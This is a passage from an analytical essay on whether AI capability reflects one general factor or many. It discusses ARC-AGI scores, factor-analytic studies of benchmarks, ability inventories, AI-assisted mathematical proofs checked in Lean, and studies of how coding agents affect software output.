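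The designers didn't promise that a machine with a perfect score would be generally intelligent, so it is partly unfair to object that the foundation changes the target whenever a machine reaches it. Case and Danger describe the original test as a check for the bare minimum of fluid intelligence, and compare it to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers used as a first exercise in machine vision. Chollet also said in advance, in the spring of 2026, that any rapid improvement in scores on version 3 would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement came within six months, so it counts as real progress by his own standard.

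The objection has more force against estimates of how much remains. The designers look for tasks that people can do and machines can't, and discard the rest, so they'll find a gap as long as one such task exists. A gap shows that the remainder isn't zero, but not whether the tasks they found are one in ten of what people can do or one in ten thousand. To learn that, someone would have to sample tasks without knowing how machines do on them, then count the failures.

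People were right to say that a near-perfect score on version 2, a hard test of rule induction, left out a great deal. In July 2026, a model with 92.5 percent on that version could score 7.8 percent on version 3. But general-purpose models acquired the missing abilities, such as exploring and keeping track of their own reasoning, within months, without anyone building a separate part for each.

ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to release in the first three months of 2027, will target what it calls the invention gap. According to Faisal, the tasks will require a solver to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize says on its *ARC-AGI* page that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery. That claim is hard to defend after the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, and the foundation itself now makes a finer distinction. It says AI can work exhaustively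 through open problems once people have formalised them, and that this takes the same skills as solving version 3. On that account, AI still lacks the ability to find the problem, or the terms in which to state it.

A test of invention will be difficult to design in a way the earlier versions were not. The foundation has so far kept only tasks that ordinary people can solve without training, which is why a machine's failure was informative. But most people seldom invent anything substantial. Tasks that ordinary testers can solve may therefore require only a small step beyond known ideas, and most people will fail tasks that require real invention. A low machine score on those harder tasks would show a gap between AI and exceptional people, but it would no longer be evidence that AI lacks a component of intelligence that all healthy adults share.

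The first scores will still be informative if the foundation publishes them for both harnesses. If the models that reached 100 percent on version 3 start near zero again with their reasoning preserved, invention draws on something that three rounds of tests didn't measure. If they start at 40 or 50 percent, they already had much of what invention requires.

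## One general ability or many in AI benchmarks

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The ARC-AGI puzzles are one benchmark, and others cover science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Spearman asked whether pupils who did well in French also did well in mathematics, and researchers now ask the same kind of question about models. If one ability lies behind most benchmark scores, a good pattern test might capture most of what makes one model better than another. If there are many, someone has to list them and decide how much weight to give each.

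### A general factor among models

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, whereas *g* usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent on human tests. Every benchmark had a high loading on this factor, from .77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, to .94 for a set of graduate-level science questions. Benchmarks of programming, following instructions and reasoning over long documents fell in between.

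But models differ in ways that people don't. The largest can have more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the smallest. A large model tends to beat a small one at nearly everything, and that alone would produce a general factor.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, on 19 tasks such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects that people swap. One dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance shared across tasks. Model size accounted for about 47 percent of the differences between models on that factor, and Kearns concluded that the factor is best understood as a proxy for size.

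Other results in the same study make that conclusion doubtful. If size were the only thing two tasks had in common, the correlation between them would equal the product of their correlations with size. Size accounted for at most 52 percent of the variance in any one task, so the tasks would correlate with each other at no more than about .52. The actual average was .64. When Kearns subtracted the score that size predicts from each task, the average correlation fell only to .48.

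Kearns also fitted a model that includes size and lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The dominant factor disappeared, and three main factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the three factors came from the curve and not from accounting for size. Factor analysis can also divide the same shared variance among several factors in many equally good ways, so neither result settles how many abilities the models have.

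Many models on such a ranking are closely related because developers adapt one another's open models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed an earlier set from the same ranking in 2024 and cut it from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. According to Kearns's summary, they still found a general factor that accounted for 66 percent of the variance, and model size accounted for only 25 percent of the differences between models on that factor.

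### What rose and what fell

A model's release date has a similar effect to its size, because developers build each model to improve on the last. Two benchmarks with nothing else in common would correlate if scores on both went up every year. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured how much of the general factor among models, which it calls G, comes from this trend.

The main analysis covered 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. Krakauer used principal component analysis, the method Clearer Thinking used in its study of people. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. Release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in each benchmark, so Krakauer subtracted the trend over time and repeated the analysis. Krakauer also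 analysed models released within a few months of each other, which the trend hardly affects.

| Models | Number | Variance accounted for by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90 percent |
| All, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 77 percent |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92 percent |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77 percent |

The "rise" in the title refers to the 92 percent of 2023 and early 2024, when companies were all training larger networks on more text and their models improved at everything together. Krakauer attributes the "fall", a drop to 77 percent, to companies specialising in areas such as programming or long chains of reasoning. After September 2024 a second component seemed to separate reasoning at length from recalling facts, but only four models had the necessary scores, too few for a statistical test.

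The fall is less certain than the title suggests. Each period has only seven models, so one unusual model can change the figure a lot. The average score also rose from 59 to 80 percent between the periods, and when most models score near a benchmark's maximum, it can no longer separate them, which weakens its correlations with the others. The lower figure is still high. After Krakauer removed the trend, the five benchmarks correlated at .71 on average, so Spearman's method would give a general factor of about 71 percent, close to the 75 percent Haznitrama and colleagues found with newer benchmarks and many more models.

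Krakauer also subtracted the general component from each score and found that most of the remainders correlated negatively. Krakauer took this as a sign of trade-offs, in which a model gets better at one thing at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, as these did, each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, which by itself gives an average correlation of about −.25. Krakauer's average was −.24. The way the remainders grouped is better evidence of separate abilities. Those for competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at .59, and those for school arithmetic and programming at .53.

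Neither Kearns nor Krakauer could remove the effect of shared training. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and tune them to do well on known benchmarks. If two benchmarks both depend on text that a company has collected well, its model will do well on both, even if no single ability connects them. This explanation resembles Thomson's sampling theory of human intelligence.

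A general factor also can't reveal an ability that every model lacks. If all 156 models scored zero on a benchmark, their scores would not vary, so they could not correlate with scores on other benchmarks. As in studies of people, the analysis misses abilities that no test measures and abilities that all the models have equally. Developers first trained all these models by statistical prediction, so comparing the models can't show how much of their ability comes from that training.

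### Simple tests for models

Haznitrama and colleagues suspected that the usual benchmarks miss simpler abilities. They gave ten models from 2025 adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The first was Raven's matrices, both in pictures and in a text version whose cells contain strings of characters that follow rules, such as having an even number of vowels. The second was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In the third, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening a box that can't contain one.

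A model's average on these tests correlated at .86 with its average on 11 standard benchmarks, so the models ranked in much the same order on the simple tasks as on the hard ones. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .50 to .97. The picture version of Raven's correlated at only .09 with the benchmark average, with a plausible range from −.57 to .68. Raven's accounts for about half of the variance in *g* in people, but it predicted almost nothing about general capability in these models, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate relation.

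This is probably because the picture items measured how well a model reads images more than how well it finds rules. GPT-5 got 28 percent of them right, and the best of the ten, an open Chinese model called Qwen3-VL, got 49 percent. People average 81 percent, and guessing gives 12.5. On the text version, GPT-5 scored 54 percent when it could choose from eight answers, while nine human volunteers averaged 43 percent. Haznitrama and colleagues attribute the low picture scores more to weak abstract reasoning, because hints about which patterns to look for made no reliable difference. But a model that misreads the figures can't make much use of hints about their patterns.

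Picture scores correlated at .87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, but only six models had both scores. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 31 percent on ARC-AGI-2, while none of the others reached 10 percent. Without that model, the correlation falls to about .65. These results suggest that the two tests may measure the same thing, but showing that would take many more models.

The box task shows that a model and a person can fail the same test for different reasons. Eleven people scored .90 on average, where 1 is perfect, and .98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was forgetting. Models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5 went from .63 to .99 when the researchers added text descriptions of the boxes. Across all the versions of the box and card tasks, the order of difficulty was roughly the same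 as for people only for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For the other eight models, it was unrelated to the human order or ran against it.

### An inventory of ten abilities

Starting from a list of abilities can reveal what all the models lack. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. It takes ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, weights each at 10 percent, and describes tasks for each in enough detail that anyone can grade a model by hand. A score of 100 percent would mean AGI.

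| Domain | What a model has to do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Know common sense, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand and produce text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solve new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Hold and change words, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
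| Long-term memory storage | Learn and keep new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall quickly and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpret and create images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understand and produce speech and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5, the newest model in the table, still illustrates how the scheme works, though later models have passed it on many tests. It got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. It could use what was in its current conversation but could not remember it the following week. GPT-4 also scored zero on storing new memories, so a factor analysis of the two models would have missed the gap that Hendrycks and colleagues considered perhaps the most important.

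Within on-the-spot reasoning, rule induction is worth 4 of the 10 points, deduction and understanding other people's thoughts are worth 2 each, and planning and adapting to feedback are worth 1 each. A matrix test therefore covers about 4 percent of this inventory. Including the recognition of images and speech would raise pattern recognition's share to about 12 percent at most.

Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC-AGI puzzles in the reasoning domain. GPT-5 scored about 10 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent about a year later, which was some of the fastest progress of 2026. If GPT-5 had made only that improvement, its total under their scheme would have risen from 57 to at most 60, because it lacked 3 points in reasoning.

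That result depends on how the domains are weighted. On-the-spot reasoning counts for 10 percent because Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight all ten domains equally. They say they did so to favour breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. If one domain had half of the total weight and the other nine shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 76 percent with mathematics as the heavy domain and 32 percent with memory storage.

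The weights also produce an odd result for people, because planning is worth only 1 point. EVR, the accountant whose life fell apart after frontal surgery, did well on the card-sorting test that Hendrycks and colleagues use to measure adapting to feedback, so he might have lost only a point or two on this inventory. Although it covers more abilities than any matrix test, it might show his impairment only slightly more than his IQ did.

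### When one ability is missing

Adding up points assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90 percent overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

The geometric mean of the ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 57 percent and its geometric mean is 0. If its memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 percent and nothing else changed, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60 percent and the geometric mean from 0 to 54 percent. How much the improvement matters depends on whether abilities add or multiply, as in the toy case of A times B.

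Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a measure between the two, based on a family of averages:

Average(*p*) = (mean of all scores, each raised to the power *p*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. For two scores of 100 and 25, the three averages are 62.5, 50 and 40. Fourati calculates the average for every *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results. A system with equal scores everywhere keeps its full score, and an uneven one loses some of it. GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24 percent and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. (Fourati used an earlier total for GPT-5, one point higher than in the table.)

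These figures also depend on the floor used for zeros and the range of *p*. Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth of full marks to keep the formula from failing, and so reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 instead of 0. On the scores in the table, that floor gives 15, while one-thousandth would give 31 and one-billionth would give 8. The combined measure is less sensitive, since a true zero would lower it only to about 22. But averaging over *p* from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1 would raise it to about 43, and Fourati has no evidence from models that −1 to 1 is the right range.

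As an outside check, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to the 10 to 18 percent it gets on ARC-AGI-2. This is a weak argument, because a percentage of puzzles solved can't be directly compared with a percentage of human ability. By the same reasoning, models that now score above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 would have nearly all the abilities of an educated adult.

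Experiments can show whether abilities add or multiply, one pair at a time. In the harness comparisons on ARC-AGI-3, longer thinking made up for some but not all of the lost memory, which fits neither simple addition nor simple multiplication. These comparisons involved memory within one game, and the result may not hold for memory over weeks.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutions "capability contortions". Feeding a model a whole archive at the start of each task, for example, replaces long-term memory with a very large working memory. They consider this inefficient and think it will fail for work that builds on weeks of experience. Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view of tools, and compares testing a model without them to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. The choice between these views affects the score, because a model may no longer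 score zero on memory storage if notes and search tools count as part of the system.

### Do human categories fit?

A list of human abilities is a reasonable standard for a machine meant to match a human, but it may not describe how the machine's abilities are organised. Psychologists give the ability to hold things in mind one name, working memory, because it is fairly unified in people. GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text, a quarter of the marks with images and none with sound, so its total of 4 out of 10 is a poor description of its ability with any of the three.

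Kearns reports a more direct test by Ilić and Gignac (2024), who sorted benchmarks into categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, and checked whether AI models' scores grouped the same way. They could not find an acceptable fit with these categories, but a version with a general factor and one other factor, which mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge, did fit. This is only moderate evidence against applying the human categories to AI, because the researchers assigned benchmarks to abilities based on the benchmarks' descriptions, and nobody had designed the benchmarks to separate those abilities. The result is consistent with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description of AI as strange intelligence.

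Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, uses a different list of ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. It proposes testing models on unpublished tasks and comparing their scores with the spread of scores in a representative sample of adults. It treats social cognition as a separate ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues divide social skills among several domains and give the understanding of other people's thoughts 2 points out of 100. Both groups drew on psychology, so ignorance of the evidence on people can't explain their disagreement.

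Even a well-chosen list needs tests with good construct validity, which many benchmarks lack. For *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks. They found weaknesses in how researchers defined the ability in question, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks came with statistical tests for comparing models. Kearns adds that models may have seen the questions in training, some official answers are wrong, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change a model's score.

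The answer format can change how models rank. Haznitrama and colleagues tested models on the same text version of Raven's matrices with and without eight answer choices. Without the choices, GPT-5's score rose from 54 to 60.5 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56 to 38.5 percent and Grok 4 Fast's fell from 69 to 55.5 percent. This moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first.

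## Benchmark scores and real work

Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose how much weight to give each ability. In real work, an ability's weight depends on results, such as whether a shop makes money or people use a program. By late 2026 the best models were solving more than 90 percent of hard pattern puzzles, and people were using them for research, programming and business. The models' results in this work come closest to measuring how much rule induction contributes to general intelligence, because it had improved enormously while much else had stayed the same.

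### The proofs of 2026

High scores carried over best to mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu*. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once.

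Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns prime numbers, which get rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25 percent of the numbers up to 100 but about 7.8 percent of those up to a million. The hypothesis limits how far the true count of primes can stray from a formula for estimating it.

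*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes at length from a four-page note in which Alpöge described who did what. Mathematicians had already proved a counterpart of the hypothesis that concerns functions instead of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, uses a property called multiplicity that is hard to find among whole numbers. Alpöge had a toy problem in which two very different ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, where a chain of operations called theta lifts could stand in for multiplicity. Claude then supplied steps that astonished him, such as suggesting a chain of length √*X* for a sum of length *X*.

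Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Alpöge's part relied on a resemblance between an unsolved problem and a solved one, which is what Diau means by pattern matching, while Claude did a large part of what most people would call the reasoning. Their division of the work therefore doesn't match the distinction between reasoning and pattern recognition.

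The third participant was Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long, too long for any person to read. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small program called the kernel checks the proof by applying the basic rules of logic literally, whereas a language model works statistically. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Lean can't tell whether the statement at the top of the file is the problem that mathematicians care about, so people have to check that. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

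### Guessing and checking

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in more detail. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to keep going, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

| Task | Copies of Claude |
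|---|---|
| Developed the key mathematical ideas | 2 |
| Contributed ideas to those two | 13 |
| Tried to find new ideas and failed | 30 |
| Checked the arguments | 13 |
| Helped write the first paper | 2 |

They improved a result related to the hypothesis but didn't prove the hypothesis itself, which says that all points of a certain kind lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of them do, and Claude raised that to 67.2 percent by combining a recent line of research with a paper from 2000. This fits the view that much discovery consists of connecting things already known.

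Sumner gave almost no mathematical guidance and Alpöge gave a good deal, but the two attempts also differed in other ways. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about a method related to Stepanov's, which nobody had in August, and the models may also have improved. The comparison is therefore consistent with a large contribution from Alpöge, but we can't use it to measure that contribution.

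A low success rate is far more useful when answers can be checked. Suppose that one attempt in 100 at a proof is correct. In 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent, and a flawless checker will find it. If the checker also passes 5 percent of the wrong attempts, about 5 correct and 25 wrong ones will pass, so an attempt that passes is right only about one time in six.

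Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, so the filter mattered a great deal. The model mattered just as much, because a program that wrote random lines of Lean would never have produced a proof for the kernel to accept. The contributions of the model and the filter don't add up to 100 percent, just as those of rule induction and memory don't in the toy case of A times B.

The proofs are good evidence that machines which began as text predictors can do some of the hardest intellectual work. They also count against Chollet's claim that trained networks have almost no ability to handle exact structure, because the network had to write the correct steps even though Lean rejected the bad ones. The proofs can't show that pattern recognition alone was enough, because the companies also train these models in other ways after text prediction, and because the systems relied heavily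 on search and checking.

Some mathematicians think the proofs offer too little understanding. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper runs to 166 dense pages, and James Maynard of Oxford told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge conceded in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". The number theorist Frank Calegari concluded that having a proof and understanding it are now two different things.

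This could point to a missing ability, since a mathematician who understands an argument can usually explain it. It could also be because people asked for a proof that a computer would accept. Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 within a week, according to thezvi. The first version was clearly not the best the system could do, although a shorter proof isn't an explanation.

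### From code to finished software

As in mathematics, a computer can check much of the work in programming, and models score very high on programming tests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much more software people produce with AI. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and Microsoft's data on when each developer first used an AI tool.

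Developers who adopt a new tool may be starting a busy period anyway, and some people currently counted as non-users may secretly use AI. So the researchers paired each adopter with a developer from the same week a year earlier who had been about as active on that date and over the previous 12 weeks. As a check, they applied the same method to programming tools that don't use AI.

The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

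| What a developer produces | Amount compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Lines of code is a poor measure of work done, since a proof can shrink by 99.6 percent and still prove the same theorem. The later rows are more meaningful. Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, so most of the gain did not reach users. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had multiplied in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any.

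The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra apps were bad or people hadn't found them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might help more.

In a second study, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed work records from more than 700 software firms between 2021 and March 2026. After firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), but the rate at which firms completed new features did not change detectably. The average time from submitting a change to merging it into the product rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of changes that reviewers sent back nearly doubled.

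The near doubling in how often reviewers sent changes back helps to explain the delay. If reviewers were only short of time, changes would wait longer, but reviewers would not send them back more often. The increase suggests that agents' code was worse in ways reviewers noticed, although reviewers may also be stricter when they know a machine wrote the code. Chen and Stratton think the bottleneck could shrink considerably if the code improves.

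### A bottleneck calculation

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the idea of a weak link. When a job has several necessary stages, the slowest one limits output, and speeding up the others helps less and less. The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, no amount of one can replace the other. The researchers estimated a low elasticity, 0.25, between what AI produces and the human effort that follows.

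A simplified version of their model has two stages, coding (C) and the human work of reviewing and releasing (R). Each starts at 1, and an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula if the two count equally:

Output = [(C⁻³ + R⁻³) ÷ 2]^(−1/3)

| Coding | Reviewing and releasing | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

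Doubling the speed of coding raises output by 21 percent, but even unlimited coding speed raises it by no more than 26 percent. Without any coding, output falls to zero. Coding's contribution is therefore 100 percent if measured by the output lost without it, but at most 26 percent if measured by the output gained from speeding up coding alone. Once coding is ten times as fast, doubling the speed of reviewing nearly doubles output, from 1.26 to 2.51 times its original level. Looking only at that step could suggest that reviewing is all that matters.

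The equal weights are an assumption, and the researchers' own model has more stages, so the figures only illustrate the effect. The formula belongs to Fourati's family of averages, with *p* = −3, so strengths make up for weaknesses less easily than in Fourati's measure. The estimate from software describes stages of work that machines and people share, and the abilities within one mind may combine differently. If they combine similarly, though, a model could have nearly perfect rule induction and still get little done, and adding a single missing ability could then greatly increase its output.

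### Whole jobs

One reason for the gap is that passing a test and doing a job well are different standards. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review fixes that AI agents had written for a well-known programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also reject some human work.

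In terms of the calculation about proofs, automated tests are a checker that accepts some wrong answers. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after comments, so METR didn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what the models could do.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 entire freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Professionals had already completed each one for pay. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The failures included corrupt files, missing parts and work below a professional standard.

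Slow institutions can't explain failures like these, because one person had done each project with the same instructions. The index is therefore better evidence of missing ability than software releases are. But the first systems tested, such as GPT-5, were also weak at pattern puzzles. We would expect low scores on both whether pattern recognition is a large or small share of intelligence. A system that scored 95 percent on the puzzles but still failed most of the projects would be stronger evidence that intelligence includes more than pattern recognition.

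Running a business takes longer than a benchmark test and has no answer key. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and answered customers, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and lost money. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. These lapses resemble EVR's in his failed building partnership.

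Anthropic suspected that part of the problem was that Claude's training to be helpful made it a poor negotiator, which would be a matter of disposition more than ability. Newer models did better in a second phase later that year, with fewer loss-making weeks. Anthropic gave part of the credit to better tools and to checklists that made the model verify prices before quoting them, though people could still trick it. The checklists did some of what the goal monitor did for BETTERAVEN, so here too a small addition outside the model removed some of the failures.

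### Three reasons for a shortfall

A system with excellent test scores may add little to output because it lacks an ability, because people and institutions slow it down, or because nobody can quickly tell whether its work is good. It helps to ask whether a very capable person in the same position would have met the same limit.

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41 percent said their list of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

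These are people's own estimates, from a study by companies that sell AI. Even if they are accurate, they are weak evidence about missing abilities. If ten brilliant graduates joined a laboratory with one microscope, its list of untested ideas would get longer too. Testing would still be limited by the microscope and by how long cells take to grow and patients take to recover.

The freelance projects are different because a capable person did finish them. The software studies fall in between. A skilled human programmer would also have to wait for a reviewer, so some of the delay comes from the review process, but reviewers would probably not send that programmer's work back twice as often.

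In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on those improvements. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results someone can verify and on open-ended ones.

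Such a gap would open for two practical reasons. During training, developers can automatically reward a model for every answer that passes a check, which gives it far more practice than human markers could supply. At work, the model can make hundreds of attempts and keep the one that passes. Neither method works for a wedding plan or a podcast, which Understanding AI gives as examples of things that models might still struggle with after solving the hardest problems in mathematics.

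Hindustan Times points out that software can't certify an answer in medicine or materials science as it can in mathematics. Checking may also take a very long time. In *Terence Tao*, a March 2026 interview with the mathematician, Patel gives the example of the solar system. Copernicus's model, with the sun at the centre and the planets in circular orbits, predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, which had the earth at the centre. Anyone judging the two models by their predictions would have rejected the better idea. Patel thinks such ideas survive through a mixture of judgment and rules of thumb that nobody can yet put into words, let alone turn into a training signal.

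This judgment may plausibly be a component of intelligence that no test measures. The history is selective, though, because people remember the unpromising ideas that turned out to be right. Kepler, who later worked out the true shape of the planets' orbits, was at first attached to a beautiful but wrong theory that the gaps between the planets matched the five regular solids, which include the cube.

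How much this gap matters also depends on how many tasks people can check. After the Riemann proof, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and that this includes making better AI. If he is right, systems that are strong only at checkable tasks could still help build successors that are strong at other tasks. The METR comparison suggests that good checks are harder to write than they look, even for code.

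### Driving, children and cats

Two days after the Riemann announcement, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, objected to a post by Elon Musk saying that superintelligence had arrived (NDTV, 2026). LeCun pointed out that there were still no "level-5" self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice and companies have billions of hours of training data. He also said that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old can do physically without prior training. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" and added that the comparison with cats was even worse.

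One person replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That is a fair point under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which counts everything a learner has experienced. Seventeen years contain about 90,000 waking hours, far more than 20. But a billion hours of driving data is still about 11,000 times that, so counting them narrows the gap LeCun described without closing it. A fuller reply would also count what evolution built into the teenager's eyes and reflexes, which Chollet calls priors.

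Another critic said that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying paying passengers. That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict LeCun, who was talking about generality rather than skill. A level-5 car must be able to drive anywhere a person could, in any conditions, and a car that is safer than people on its company's chosen routes could still be useless elsewhere.

A third reply compared LeCun to people who had mocked ChatGPT in 2024 because it couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". Models could soon do this, and they later overcame their first failures at the ARC-AGI-3 games, so today's failures are a poor guide to which gaps will last. The gap in driving has lasted longer than most, despite heavy investment.

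LeCun's comparison also treats several different machines as one. The system that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't drive cars, and a robot's clumsiness can come from its hands and sensors as well as its software. Few people would say that a brilliant mathematician who is paralysed lacks general intelligence. To find out whether the models lack something that children and cats have, researchers would need to give the same model both kinds of task. Anthropic and Andon Labs have made a start with Drone-Bench, which tests how well AI models can fly a drone.

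## Predictions about missing parts

LeCun's objection about cars, robots and cats is one of many arguments that machines still lack large parts of intelligence. These judgments are some evidence, because the people who make them often know the subject well. How much weight they deserve depends on how earlier ones turned out, and several of those were specific enough to check.

### Percepts and concepts

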